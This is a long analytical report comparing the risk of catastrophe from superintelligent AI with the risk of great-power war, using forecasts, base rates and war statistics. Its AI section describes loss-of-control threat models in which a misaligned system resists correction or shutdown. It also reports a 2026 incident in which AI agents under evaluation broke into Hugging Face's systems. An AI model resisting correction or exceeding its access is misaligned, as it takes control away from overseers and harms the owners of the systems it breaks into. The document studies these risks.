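# Comparing the risk from superintelligent AI with the risk of great-power war

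## What is being compared, and why the comparison is hard

A great-power war is direct fighting between two or more of the world's militarily strongest states. Superintelligent AI is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Records of great-power wars go back centuries, but nobody has yet built a superintelligent AI. Researchers who study global disasters treat both as possible causes of a catastrophe, which here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within about five years (the threshold varies widely between authors). Both could also cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Governments, foundations and people choosing a career have limited money and time for these dangers, and some want to know which is greater and by how much.

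### How a great-power war could start and grow

There is no official list of great powers. Historians decide by judgement, while one question on the forecasting website Metaculus uses the ten states with the largest military budgets. *Great power conflict*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites that question among its evidence. The definition affects which wars count. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from late 1950, but whether that was a great-power war depends on whether China was a great power at the time. Sending weapons to another country's war, as Western states have done in Ukraine, does not count.

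Such a war could begin by accident. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 pilot collecting data on Soviet nuclear tests made a navigation error over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102s carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He corrected his course before the Soviet and American fighters met. One side could read a mistake like this as an attack, and nuclear missiles leave very little time to find out otherwise.

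Most wars, though, have started because a leader chose to fight. That is puzzling, since a settlement would nearly always do both sides less harm. The economist Chris Blattman's *Why We Fight* (2022) gives five explanations. Leaders may not suffer the harm themselves, may want revenge or glory, may be unsure how strong the rival is and fight because they think it is bluffing, or may misjudge the rival. The fifth explanation is the commitment problem, which 80,000 Hours places at the core of relations between the United States and China. If one state is growing faster than the other, a bargain that looks fair today will look unfair to the rising state in ten years, and that state cannot credibly promise not to reopen it. The other state may then prefer to fight while it is still strong. Taiwan is the most obvious place for this to happen.

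How far the fighting would spread is much harder to foresee. The Correlates of War dataset, a standard source, lists 95 wars between states since 1816. The median war killed 8,000 people in battle, but the average is 334,000 because a few wars grew very large. The Second World War, with almost 17 million battle deaths, accounts for more than half of the total. Today's arsenals hold around 10,000 nuclear warheads, many at least ten times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. A nuclear exchange could kill tens of millions of people within hours, and many more could starve afterwards if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate. A state facing ruinous defeat also has a reason to use weapons it would otherwise avoid, including biological ones.

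### What could go wrong with superintelligent AI

Superintelligent AI is different from the "killer robots" of public debate, which are autonomous weapons that already exist and are far from superintelligent. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, judged that such weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, and worried more about AI in and around nuclear forces. Both uses of ordinary AI could make war worse. The concern about superintelligence is that a system might outthink everyone who tries to direct it, or serve someone with terrible aims.

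Loss of control is the route researchers discuss most. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, forty experts working under a mandate from the UN General Assembly, uses the term for cases where an AI system acts on its own and people cannot reliably steer it, limit it or shut it down. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions for it in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A misaligned goal is one the developers did not intend. Developers shape a modern AI's aims by rewarding behaviour during training, rather than writing them in directly, so a system can learn to earn the reward while pursuing something else. Such a system would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not pursue its goal if people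 switched it off, and a superintelligent one might succeed.

Bengio was responding to an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said that all three conditions had come together in a real system. People stopped the agents, so the incident is evidence that the conditions exist but is little evidence of how often they would lead to a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about this route, goes much further. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, it will cause an unprecedented catastrophe.

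The second route is misuse, in which people deliberately use an obedient system to cause harm. Bengio told reporters that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The UN panel lists cyberattacks and biological threats among the possible misuses.

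A small group might also use AI to seize power and keep it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. An AI that did all their jobs would remove that check. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports Bengio's fear that some people may "seek to abuse the power that AI could give them". It also reports that computing power is already concentrated, with the United States holding 75% of the capacity of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Counting deaths is not enough to compare this risk with war, because a permanent seizure of power could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people, whereas a war could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors able to rebuild.

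### Probability, evidence and harm

For events like these, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone expects the event given the evidence. Someone who gives a war a 30% chance expects it as strongly as they expect to draw a red ball at random from a bag of 100 balls, 30 of which are red. Two informed people can give different probabilities without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

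Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. 80,000 Hours counts about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years. That gives an annual hazard of 2%, where the annual hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the chance of *n* years without a war is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For 80 years at 2%, that is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one war is about 80%.

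If the reference class includes only the years since 1945, it contains no great-power wars in about eighty years (leaving Korea aside), and the estimated risk is lower. People who prefer this shorter record argue that nuclear deterrence, trade and the spread of democracy have changed the world so much that we can learn little about today's risk from the wars of the 1700s. They may be right, but even with a 2% annual risk, there would be a one in five chance of eighty years without such a war, so we can't tell from the data which reference class is right.

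A record without the event is still informative. In Eevee's (2022) forum thread *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that nobody has yet seen the worst kinds of nuclear war, which puts a rough bound on their probability. The same reasoning applies to great-power war. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of eighty years of peace would be about 1 in 4,600, so the record all but excludes a risk that high. At 0.5% a year the chance would be 67%, a little more than three times the chance at 2%, so the record is rather weak evidence for 0.5% over 2%. No such argument is available for superintelligent AI, as Shah noted of advanced AI generally. We have had no years of exposure to it, so the absence of a disaster so far is almost no evidence about its risk.

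A decision should take into account how harmful each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Expected loss combines the two by multiplying each outcome's probability by its harm and adding the results. If one danger has a one-in-five chance of killing a million people and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion, their expected losses are 200,000 and one million deaths. The second danger is far less likely, but its expected loss is five times as large.

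All of this assumes that someone can supply the probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where no one can calculate them. Later writers often call this ambiguity, meaning that the evidence does not single out one probability. In a treatise published the same year, John Maynard Keynes compared two urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls and the other with an unknown proportion. Someone about to draw a ball may put the chance of white at one half for both urns, but the estimate for the first rests on much more evidence, or in Keynes's term, has more "weight". In 1937 he listed the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention among matters that have no calculable probability. These examples count against treating war as the calculable risk and technology as the unknowable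 one.

Either danger raises three separate questions: how probable it is, how sure we can be of that probability, and how bad it would be. People arguing about AI and war often confuse them. How well we understand a danger is separate from how large it is, so the long record of wars does not show that war is the larger danger. The lack of any such record for AI, even if it makes the fear speculative, does not show that the danger is small. Astronomers understand large asteroid impacts quite well, and the chance of one this century is tiny. Many scientists and strategists did not know whether nuclear weapons would work until somebody tested one. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

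War is also less well understood than its long record suggests. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and Genghis Khan's conquests probably killed about 9.5% over two decades. War therefore has no clear past case of a catastrophe that reaches the 10% threshold either, and any estimate must extrapolate from smaller wars or reason about weapons that nobody has used on that scale. This makes the ranges that 80,000 Hours gives, which lean on forecasts from 2023, much wider for the worst outcomes. It considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for a great-power war in the coming decades, a factor of five. Its range for an existential catastrophe that war causes directly within a century is 0.05% to 2%, a factor of forty.

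### The comparison in public life

People compare the two dangers anyway. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter, also signed.

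The word "alongside" does not commit the signatories to the view that the two dangers are equally probable or equally bad. The sentence also pairs extinction from AI with nuclear war of any size, and many people would probably survive a nuclear war. Nuclear war is also not the same as great-power war, because the great powers could fight without nuclear weapons and two lesser states could use them.

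In his farewell speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named war and AI among "four great tests of power". According to The Korea Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), he urged AI rivals to manage "shared existential risks" together, as Cold War rivals had. He was applying a remedy for great-power war to AI, which requires no view on which danger is larger.

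*Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that nuclear war is a real threat. But it calls superintelligence "uniquely pressing" because companies are investing heavily in more capable AI, while no private firms compete to build bigger nuclear weapons. It also says that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school, which implies a probability of roughly one half or more within about eighteen years. The investment is a good reason to expect capable AI sooner, but it does not show that capable AI would kill anyone, so most of that probability has to come from a separate argument.

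A comparison that improves on these statements has to be made in steps. The first is to choose one outcome, one period and one measure of loss for both dangers, since otherwise the figures won't be comparable. The next is to estimate the risk of war from past wars, and the risk from AI from a different kind of evidence. Expert forecasts can correct both estimates, once it is clear how much trust such forecasts deserve. The rival estimates then have to be combined into figures on the same scale, and where they remain in dispute, the comparison needs a rule for acting without agreed odds. The two totals can't simply be added, because a race to build AI could bring on a war and a war could make the race more reckless. The last step is to decide how to divide attention and money, which also depends on how much good an extra dollar or researcher would do in each field.

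## Choosing one outcome, period and measure of loss for both risks

80,000 Hours puts the chance of some kind of war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. Comparing that with a forecast of, say, a 5% chance of human extinction from AI this century wouldn't show that war is the bigger danger, because the war could be a border clash that kills a few hundred soldiers, and the forecasts cover different periods. Differences in the assumptions behind the forecasts and in the kind of loss they count can also distort the comparison.

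### How severe an outcome to count

A low threshold for loss makes war look like the greater risk, because even brief fighting between American and Chinese forces would count as a great-power war. But by the same standard, any serious loss of control over an AI system should count too, and that already happened in the Hugging Face break-in of 2026. With a threshold this low, both probabilities are high and neither is much use for estimating the risk of catastrophe.

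Ten million deaths is a higher threshold, but it still makes war look like the greater risk, because wars have killed that many people before and no AI system has come anywhere near it. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about twelve times the 66 million who died in the Second World War, so at that threshold past wars are much weaker evidence that war is the greater risk.

Choosing extinction as the outcome makes AI look like the greater risk. Leaders fighting a war have a very strong incentive to stop before everyone is dead, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might have no reason to stop. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, nuclear war ranked above AI as a risk of killing a tenth of humanity, but below it as a risk of extinction.

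### How much the wording of a forecast matters

Metaculus combines its volunteers' forecasts into a single figure for each question. Its war questions sound alike but cover very different things. 80,000 Hours collected the March 2023 figures, and the later ones come from Metaculus's pages.

| Question | What has to happen | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Next great-power war | Two of the ten largest military spenders are at war: a formal declaration, or occupied territory and at least 250 casualties, or media reports that call it a war | Median date 2048 (March 2023) |
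| World War Three before 2050 | More than 10 million people die, and the countries involved have over 30% of world GDP or over half of world population | 20% (March 2023), 22% (September 2026) |
| World war before 2151 | Over 0.5% of humanity dies in a war involving most countries and most of the world's people, across four continents; or over 1% dies in a somewhat less widespread war | 52% (March 2023), 60% (November 2025) |
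| Global thermonuclear war by 2070 | Three countries each detonate at least 10 sizeable warheads abroad, or two countries each detonate at least 50 | 11% (March 2023) |
| Nuclear detonation in war by 2050 | One is enough | 31% (March 2023), 25% (November 2025) |

The Metaculus question *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett 2020) opened in May 2020, and the combined forecast was July 2035. Metaculus later settled it as 21 April 2024, though few historians would say a great-power war began then. The war between Russia and Ukraine probably counted because Ukraine's wartime budget had become one of the ten largest in the world. If so, the forecasters misjudged the effect of a definition rather than relations between the great powers. A similar question defines great powers by GDP, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Its median forecast is April 2045, but only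 19 people have answered it.

The larger questions also have gaps. If India and Pakistan each fired fifty nuclear weapons at the other, that would count as a global thermonuclear war. Even with tens of millions dead, it would not count as World War Three unless much larger economies joined in. The definition of thermonuclear war also excludes an attack in which one country fires a hundred warheads at an enemy unable to retaliate.

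About 3,300 people have contributed to Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which makes its 22% the best-supported of these numbers. The forecast changes with the news and was 25% in June 2026. Some forecasts have changed more. The combined forecast for *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021) halved between June 2023 and October 2025, to 10%. Setting a lower threshold for what counts as war can make a bigger difference than either change. Forecasters gave a 49% chance that armed conflict between the United States and China will kill at least 100 people before 2050, in a question related to Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025).

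None of these questions is about the loss of a tenth of humanity, but two of them together allow a rough estimate. Metaculus' *How much will world population decline after World War 3* had a median answer of 4.12% in October 2024, with a quarter of the combined forecast below 1.07% and a quarter above 30%. This puts the chance of a fall of at least 10%, given such a war, between a quarter and a half. Multiplying by the 22% chance of the war itself gives a 5% to 11% chance of a loss that large before 2050. This estimate deserves little weight, because only 24 people had answered the population question and a fall in population is not quite the same as deaths. It does show that a catastrophe on this scale is much less likely than a world war, since forecasters mostly expect such a war to stay below the 10% threshold.

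### Choosing a period, and converting between periods

Choosing a short period makes war look like a larger risk relative to superintelligent AI, because the weapons and rivalries already exist and the AI does not. The World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts shows this effect. Harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th among risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list, according to the summary reprinted in MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* (2026).

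Forecasts for different periods need converting before anyone can compare them. If the annual hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance *P* of at least one event in *t* years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^t

and the hazard behind a given *P* is h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/t). As an example, the author of the 80,000 Hours profile once estimated a 45% chance of a major great-power war in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. The hazard is 1 − 0.55^(1/77), or about 0.77% a year. For the 27 years to 2050, the formula then gives 1 − 0.9923^27, or about 19%. (The profile gives 22%, which seems to be a slip.) Simply scaling 45% by 27/77 would give 16%. That shortcut does little damage when the probabilities are small, but it breaks down over long periods: 2% a year for 80 years would come to 160%.

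The formula depends on a constant hazard, but the forecasters do not seem to expect one. In March 2023 they gave a 25% chance of a great-power war by 2031, 50% by 2048 and 75% by 2088, and an 8% chance of no such war before 2200. These forecasts imply a hazard of about 3.5% a year until 2031, 2.4% until 2048, 1.7% until 2088 and 1% after that. The forecasters may have thought the 2020s were unusually dangerous. But the implied hazard would also fall if the true hazard were constant but unknown, because each decade without a war would be a reason to think it had been low all along.

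For superintelligent AI the assumption is much worse. The hazard is close to zero until somebody builds such a system, or comes near to it. It could then rise steeply, and later fall again if researchers learn to control these systems reliably. When the hazard changes from year to year, the chances of getting through each year have to be multiplied separately:

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ)

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is zero for five years, 2% a year for the next ten, and 0.1% a year for the remaining 85 years of the century. The chance of a disaster over the century is 1 − 0.98^10 × 0.999^85, or about 25%. Someone who knew only that total and used the constant-hazard formula would get 4% for the first fifteen years, when the correct figure is 18%. They would also get more than 1% for the first five years, when the hazard is zero. Converting a forecast of AI risk from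 one period to another therefore requires a view on when superintelligence will arrive.

### What each forecast assumes

Many AI forecasts, including MIRI's, assume that somebody builds superintelligence, while the 22% for World War Three is unconditional. To compare them, the forecaster has to multiply the chance of disaster given superintelligence by the chance that somebody builds it in the period. If those were 30% and 50%, the figure to compare with war would be 15%. Quoting the 30% would make AI look twice as dangerous as the forecaster believes it is. The risk of war can be overstated in the same way, for instance if someone quotes the chance of nuclear use given that Chinese and American forces are already fighting.

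Some forecasts can't be converted to a common period because their end date depends on an event whose timing is unknown. In October 2025, 60 Metaculus forecasters gave an 8% chance that a third world war would have happened by five years after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can). That is far below the 22% for a world war before 2050, but the two figures may not conflict, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

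People who warn of a catastrophe also tend to assume that nobody will act on the warning. The chance of a catastrophe is higher if governments do nothing than if they respond as they probably would, so a fair comparison uses the same assumption for both risks. It also needs a rule for counting deaths in a war set off by a race to build AI. One option is to count, for each risk, every death that would not have happened without it. Deaths in such a war then count towards both risks, so the totals can be used to rank the risks but should not be added together.

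### What counts as loss

Even among wars, which one was worst depends on the measure. Of the wars since 1816, the Second World War had the most battle deaths, but the Paraguayan War of 1864–70 killed the largest share of the warring countries' people in battle, at 30 soldiers for every 1,000 citizens. Including civilians, the Paraguayan War may have killed a quarter of Paraguay's population. Hardly anyone outside South America mentions it in discussions of catastrophe, because the dead were a small share of the world's population.

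Measuring loss by economic damage makes war look like the larger risk, particularly over a short period. A blockade or a limited war over Taiwan could disrupt trade worldwide while killing relatively few people. But economic output is a poor measure of the worst outcomes. It gives less weight to deaths in poor countries, where people produce less that has a market price, and it could miss a permanent seizure of power altogether, since a tyranny run by AI might have a booming economy.

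Whether to count future generations affects the comparison more than any other choice. If only people now alive count, extinction is at most ten times as bad as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of them. Counting future generations too could make extinction thousands of times as bad, because survivors of the smaller catastrophe can rebuild and have descendants.

Counting future people can change which risk ranks higher. In an invented example, a world of 8 billion people faces a 5% chance of a war that kills 800 million and a 0.4% chance that AI kills everyone. If only the living count, the expected loss is 40 million deaths from war and 32 million from AI, so war is the larger danger. The second measure also counts the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, and assumes that humanity would recover fully from the war. AI is then the larger danger if there would have been more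 than 2 billion of these people, about as many as are now born in fifteen years. With 100 billion, the expected loss from AI is more than ten times that from war.

This disagreement does not always affect which risk ranks higher. With the two outcomes in the example, someone who cares only about people alive today will still rank AI first if extinction from AI is more than a tenth as probable as the war. Someone who puts both at 5%, for instance, can rank AI first without considering future generations. The disagreement affects the ranking only when extinction from AI seems much less likely than a catastrophic war, as it does to many sceptics of AI risk.

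Concern for the future does not always make AI the greater worry, either. Some philosophers doubt that preventing someone's existence harms anyone, but they may still care a great deal about the people who will exist in any case. And 80,000 Hours argues that even a war on the scale of the Second World War, which would not come close to causing extinction, could reshape international institutions and the balance of power for a very long time. If that happened while states were deciding how to govern dangerous technologies, the war's worst effects might come long after the fighting. The example relied mainly on the assumption of full recovery, which could then be wrong.

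The most useful main question is probably how likely each danger is to kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. That threshold excludes border clashes and AI accidents, and the period is long enough that the exact arrival date of superintelligence matters less. The forecasts should be unconditional. Existential catastrophe needs a separate question, because a death toll would miss a permanent seizure of power and because people disagree so much about how to weigh the future. Readers mainly interested in the next two decades can ask both questions again with 2050 as the end date.

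### How official bodies set their scales

Governments and international organisations rank dangers in their own ways, but none of their methods makes quite this comparison. The UK's National Risk Register rates each acute risk by the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event. It treats chronic risks, which build up over years, separately. This suits a government deciding how many hospital beds or generators it may need soon, but it is a poor fit for superintelligent AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. The assessment also treats AI as a chronic influence on other dangers rather than as an acute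 risk.

The likelihood floor could also exclude the worst wars. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war at 0.05% to 2% in a century, or between one in 200,000 and one in 5,000 a year. The low end is below the British floor, despite the extreme harm such a war would cause.

Choosing one scenario to represent a whole category can leave out important features of the others. Influenza was the top-rated risk on the UK register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues recount that the preparations did not allow for the symptomless spread that made COVID-19 so hard to contain. Their account of the register is not neutral, because they argue for a rival method that tests what a government could do in many different crises instead of ranking the crises. But their example is still a good reason not to plan for "a war" or "an AI disaster" as if each could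 happen in only one way.

RAND, an American research institute, selected threats by severity instead. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, covers six threats that could harm civilisation worldwide, including AI and nuclear war. This is closer to the comparison needed here, but the nuclear war category includes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and leaves out a great-power war fought with conventional or biological weapons.

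Opinion surveys get more press coverage than either. For its 2026 Global Risk Report, the United Nations asked about 1,300 people in 155 countries, from governments, business, universities and civil society, to assess 28 risks. It published the results on 15 September. According to a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위*, failure to act on climate change ranked first for importance and large-scale war fourth. War ranked fifth for how soon respondents expected it, while AI and other frontier technologies ranked twelfth. The UN's news service nonetheless wrote, in an article carried by allAfrica, that large-scale war now "tops their list of fears".

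The most quoted results are that 36% of respondents expected the effects of a large-scale war within a year and 76% within seven years. These are shares of people, but they are easy to mistake for probabilities. If every respondent put the chance of such a war within a year at 40%, and therefore named a later date as more likely, the share answering "within a year" would be zero. If they all put the chance at 60%, the share could be 100%. A moderate shift in opinion can therefore change the percentage greatly, and the percentage doesn't measure how strongly anyone holds the belief.

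The conversion formula shows the mistake, because an annual hazard of 36% would give 1 − 0.64^7, or about 96%, over seven years, not 76%. The respondents' answers are consistent, since the extra 40 points are the people who named a date between one and seven years away. By comparison, the 22% chance that Metaculus forecasters give to World War Three before 2050 works out at about 1% a year. The two questions also concern different events. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the UN asked when a significant share of humanity would feel the effects of a large-scale war, and a respondent could reasonably have been thinking of food and fuel prices after a regional one.

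Ranks discard even more information. In the survey's first edition, the *UN Global Risk Report* defined importance as a combination of how likely respondents think a risk is and how severe they think it would be. A frequent, moderate danger can therefore tie with a rare, terrible one, which hides the distinction that matters between war and superintelligent AI. Readers also can't tell from fourth and twelfth place whether respondents consider war slightly more important than AI or fifty times more. The survey's AI category is also much broader than superintelligence, because it includes every harm from AI and from other new technologies.

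The World Economic Forum uses an even blunter method for the current year. It asks each expert to pick the one risk out of 33 most likely to cause a global crisis, then ranks the risks by how many experts picked them (*Global Risks Report 2026*, Appendix B). A risk that every expert considered second most likely would therefore score zero. In the 2026 edition, 14% picked armed conflict between states.

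Both surveys are better evidence of how much attention risks get than of how dangerous they are. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that biological risks fell eight places in the UN's ranking of how soon each risk might arrive, but nothing suggests that pathogens had become less dangerous in two years. The UN gave a similar warning about the environmental risks that slipped down its list, and added that issues that get less attention often lose funding.

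## Estimating the risk of great-power war from past wars

Past wars are a fairly good guide to how often great powers fight, but a much poorer guide to how many people the next great-power war would kill. Estimates of the chance that a war kills everyone differ by a factor of about two billion, even when they are based on the same historical dataset.

### From a count of wars to a probability

If great-power wars still occur at a rate of two a century, or 2% a year, the chance of at least one by 2050 is 38% (1 − 0.98^24), and the chance by 2100 is 78%. The peace since 1945 does not rule out that rate, because a peace that long would still have about a one-in-five chance of occurring.

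The 2% estimate is rough because it rests on about ten wars over five centuries. If wars start at random, a count of ten is consistent with any true rate from about 1% to 3.7% a year (at the 95% confidence level). The chance of a war by 2050 could then be anywhere from 21% to 59%. This range also assumes that the world of 1700 is similar enough to ours for its wars to be a guide.

Many people think it doesn't, and would count only the years since 1945. Dividing zero wars by 81 years gives a risk of zero, which nobody believes. The usual remedy is to start with a prior, meaning a spread of rates that seemed possible before looking at the record, and then adjust it to fit the record. A common default is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which in this case has the effect of adding half a war to the count. After *k* wars in *T* years, the estimated rate is (k +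 ½)/T, and the chance of no war in the next *t* years is

(T / (T + t))^(k + ½)

There have been no great-power wars in the past 81 years, which gives an estimated rate of 0.6% a year. The estimated chance of peace until 2050 is the square root of 81/105, or 88%, where 105 is the 81 years of peace plus the 24 years until 2050. That leaves a 12% chance of war.

Counting the Korean War as a great-power war raises the estimate a great deal. With one war since 1945 instead of none, the rate is 1.9% a year and the chance of a war by 2050 is 32%, nearly as high as the estimate from five centuries. There is a good case for counting it, because China in 1950 fought an American-led army to a standstill, even though it was poor and had only just finished a civil war. The starting year also matters, since a count that begins just after a big war will tend to include fewer wars than average. But there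 is a reason to start in 1945 that doesn't depend on when the war ended, which is that nuclear weapons arrived that year.

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, had earlier combined the long and short records. He gave 65% to the view that the risk was still 2% a year and 35% to the view that it had fallen by four-fifths, to 0.4%. He meant these as the weights he would have given without knowing how long the peace had lasted. He then adjusted them for the 77 years of peace up to 2022, which had a 21% chance of happening at the higher rate and a 73% chance at the lower one. Multiplying each chance by its starting weight gives 0.137 and 0.257, so the weight on the lower rate rises to 0.257/(0.137 + 0.257), or 65%. Averaging the chances of war at the two rates with the new weights gives his 45% chance of a great-power war over the following 77 years.

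Varying the starting weight on a constant risk from 40% to 80% moves the result only between 35% and 55%. The assumed size of the fall in risk matters more. Clare chose four-fifths by judgement, and assuming a fall to 0.1% a year instead would give 29% by the same method.

| Assumption | War by 2050 | War by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two wars a century, as over the past 500 years | 38% | 78% |
| Record since 1945, without Korea | 12% | 28% |
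| Record since 1945, with Korea | 32% | 62% |
| Clare's method, with four more years of peace added | 19% | 43% |

### Has war become rarer?

*The Better Angels of Our Nature*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker, makes the best-known case that violence has declined. It covers many kinds of violence over centuries and usually measures deaths as a share of population. By that measure, violence has fallen a long way, and battle deaths have fallen since 1945.

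Several changes could explain a fall in great-power war. Nuclear weapons have made such a war far more destructive for both sides. Democracies almost never fight each other, and their share of the world's countries has risen from under 10% in 1945 to about half today. World exports also grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, according to 80,000 Hours.

Democracy can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace, though, and it provides little reassurance about China or Russia. The trade argument has better evidence, but the effect looks modest. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal found that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cut their risk of a fatal dispute by 32%. The same reduction would lower a 2% annual risk to about 1.4%, which still gives only a one in three chance of 81 years of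 peace. World trade was also at a record high shortly before the First World War. That leaves deterrence as the most plausible large cause. Deterrence can fail, as it did when India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 even though both had nuclear weapons. It may also have made wars rarer while making the worst ones deadlier.

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputed the claim that war has declined. Using Correlates of War data since 1816, he measured how often pairs of states that could plausibly fight used force against each other. He then ran a change-point test, which looks for years when the rate shifts by more than chance would explain. He found no steady decline. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period except the world wars, and the rate dropped only around the end of the Cold War, to roughly the level of the late 1800s.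 He also found no trend in how deadly wars were once they had begun.

Braumoeller's data have a weakness that could hide a real decline in war. For the years before 1920, Correlates of War counts a country as a state only if it had diplomatic missions at a certain rank with Britain and France. That leaves 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, while a looser definition gives 135. Europe had just entered a few unusually peaceful decades, so Braumoeller was comparing a peaceful part of the world in the early nineteenth century with the whole world in the late twentieth.

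In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether the postwar peace would be surprising if the underlying risk of war had not changed. He used the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, and counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five large wars, or one every 12.8 years on average.

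Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the full list, so that a war in 1980 was as likely to be huge as one in 1914. In 62% of these histories, there was a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, so luck alone would often produce such a peace. About 11% had a burst of large wars like that of 1914–39. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

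That last result is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the test. If a change would take a century and a half to show up, failing to find one after sixty years is weak evidence against it. Clauset accepts that a change may have happened, though he thinks the record rules out a dramatic one. His test also covers all wars between states, including the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s. Great powers could have stopped fighting each other while other countries fought more, leaving the totals much the same. Clauset raises a similar possibility, that peace among mainly European powers was offset by more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

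He also objects to Pinker's practice of dividing war deaths by world population, because it assumes that violence grows in step with the number of people, as if a population boom in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Population has risen so fast that this calculation will nearly always show a decline. The objection is fair when studying what causes wars, but estimating a person's chance of dying in one does require dividing by population.

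In 2015, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study extreme events, analyzed wars from about the past two thousand years. They allowed for unreliable death tolls and for the fact that no war can kill more people than exist. They found no trend in the time between very large conflicts. They also estimated that the true average death toll is considerably higher than the recorded average, because a few centuries of data will usually miss the rarest and largest events.

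These studies show that the peace since 1945 is too short to prove by itself that the risk of great-power war has fallen, but none of them shows that the risk is unchanged. The case for a decline therefore has to rest mostly on deterrence. Giving some weight to both views, as Clare's method does, seems more reasonable than being confident in either, and the exact weights are a matter of judgement.

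### Why the average war is a poor guide

Interstate wars have caused an average of 334,000 battle deaths, far above the median of 8,000. Without the Second World War, the average would fall to about 160,000. An average that depends so heavily on one war is a poor guide to how deadly the next war will be.

This is typical of a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare, but much less rare than people tend to expect. In Clauset's illustration, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would usually measure many tiny people in a row and, very occasionally, someone tall enough to change the average.

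Clauset fitted the law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, which are 54% of the total. The chance that a war kills at least *x* people in battle is then roughly

P = 0.54 × (x / 7,061)^−0.53

Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability of a war by only about 70%, so about 30% of the wars that pass 10,000 deaths should pass 100,000, and about 30% of those should pass a million. This model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about 34% between now and 2100. Clare earlier put the chance of a war that bad this century at only around 10%, partly because he gave most weight to the view that war had become less likely.

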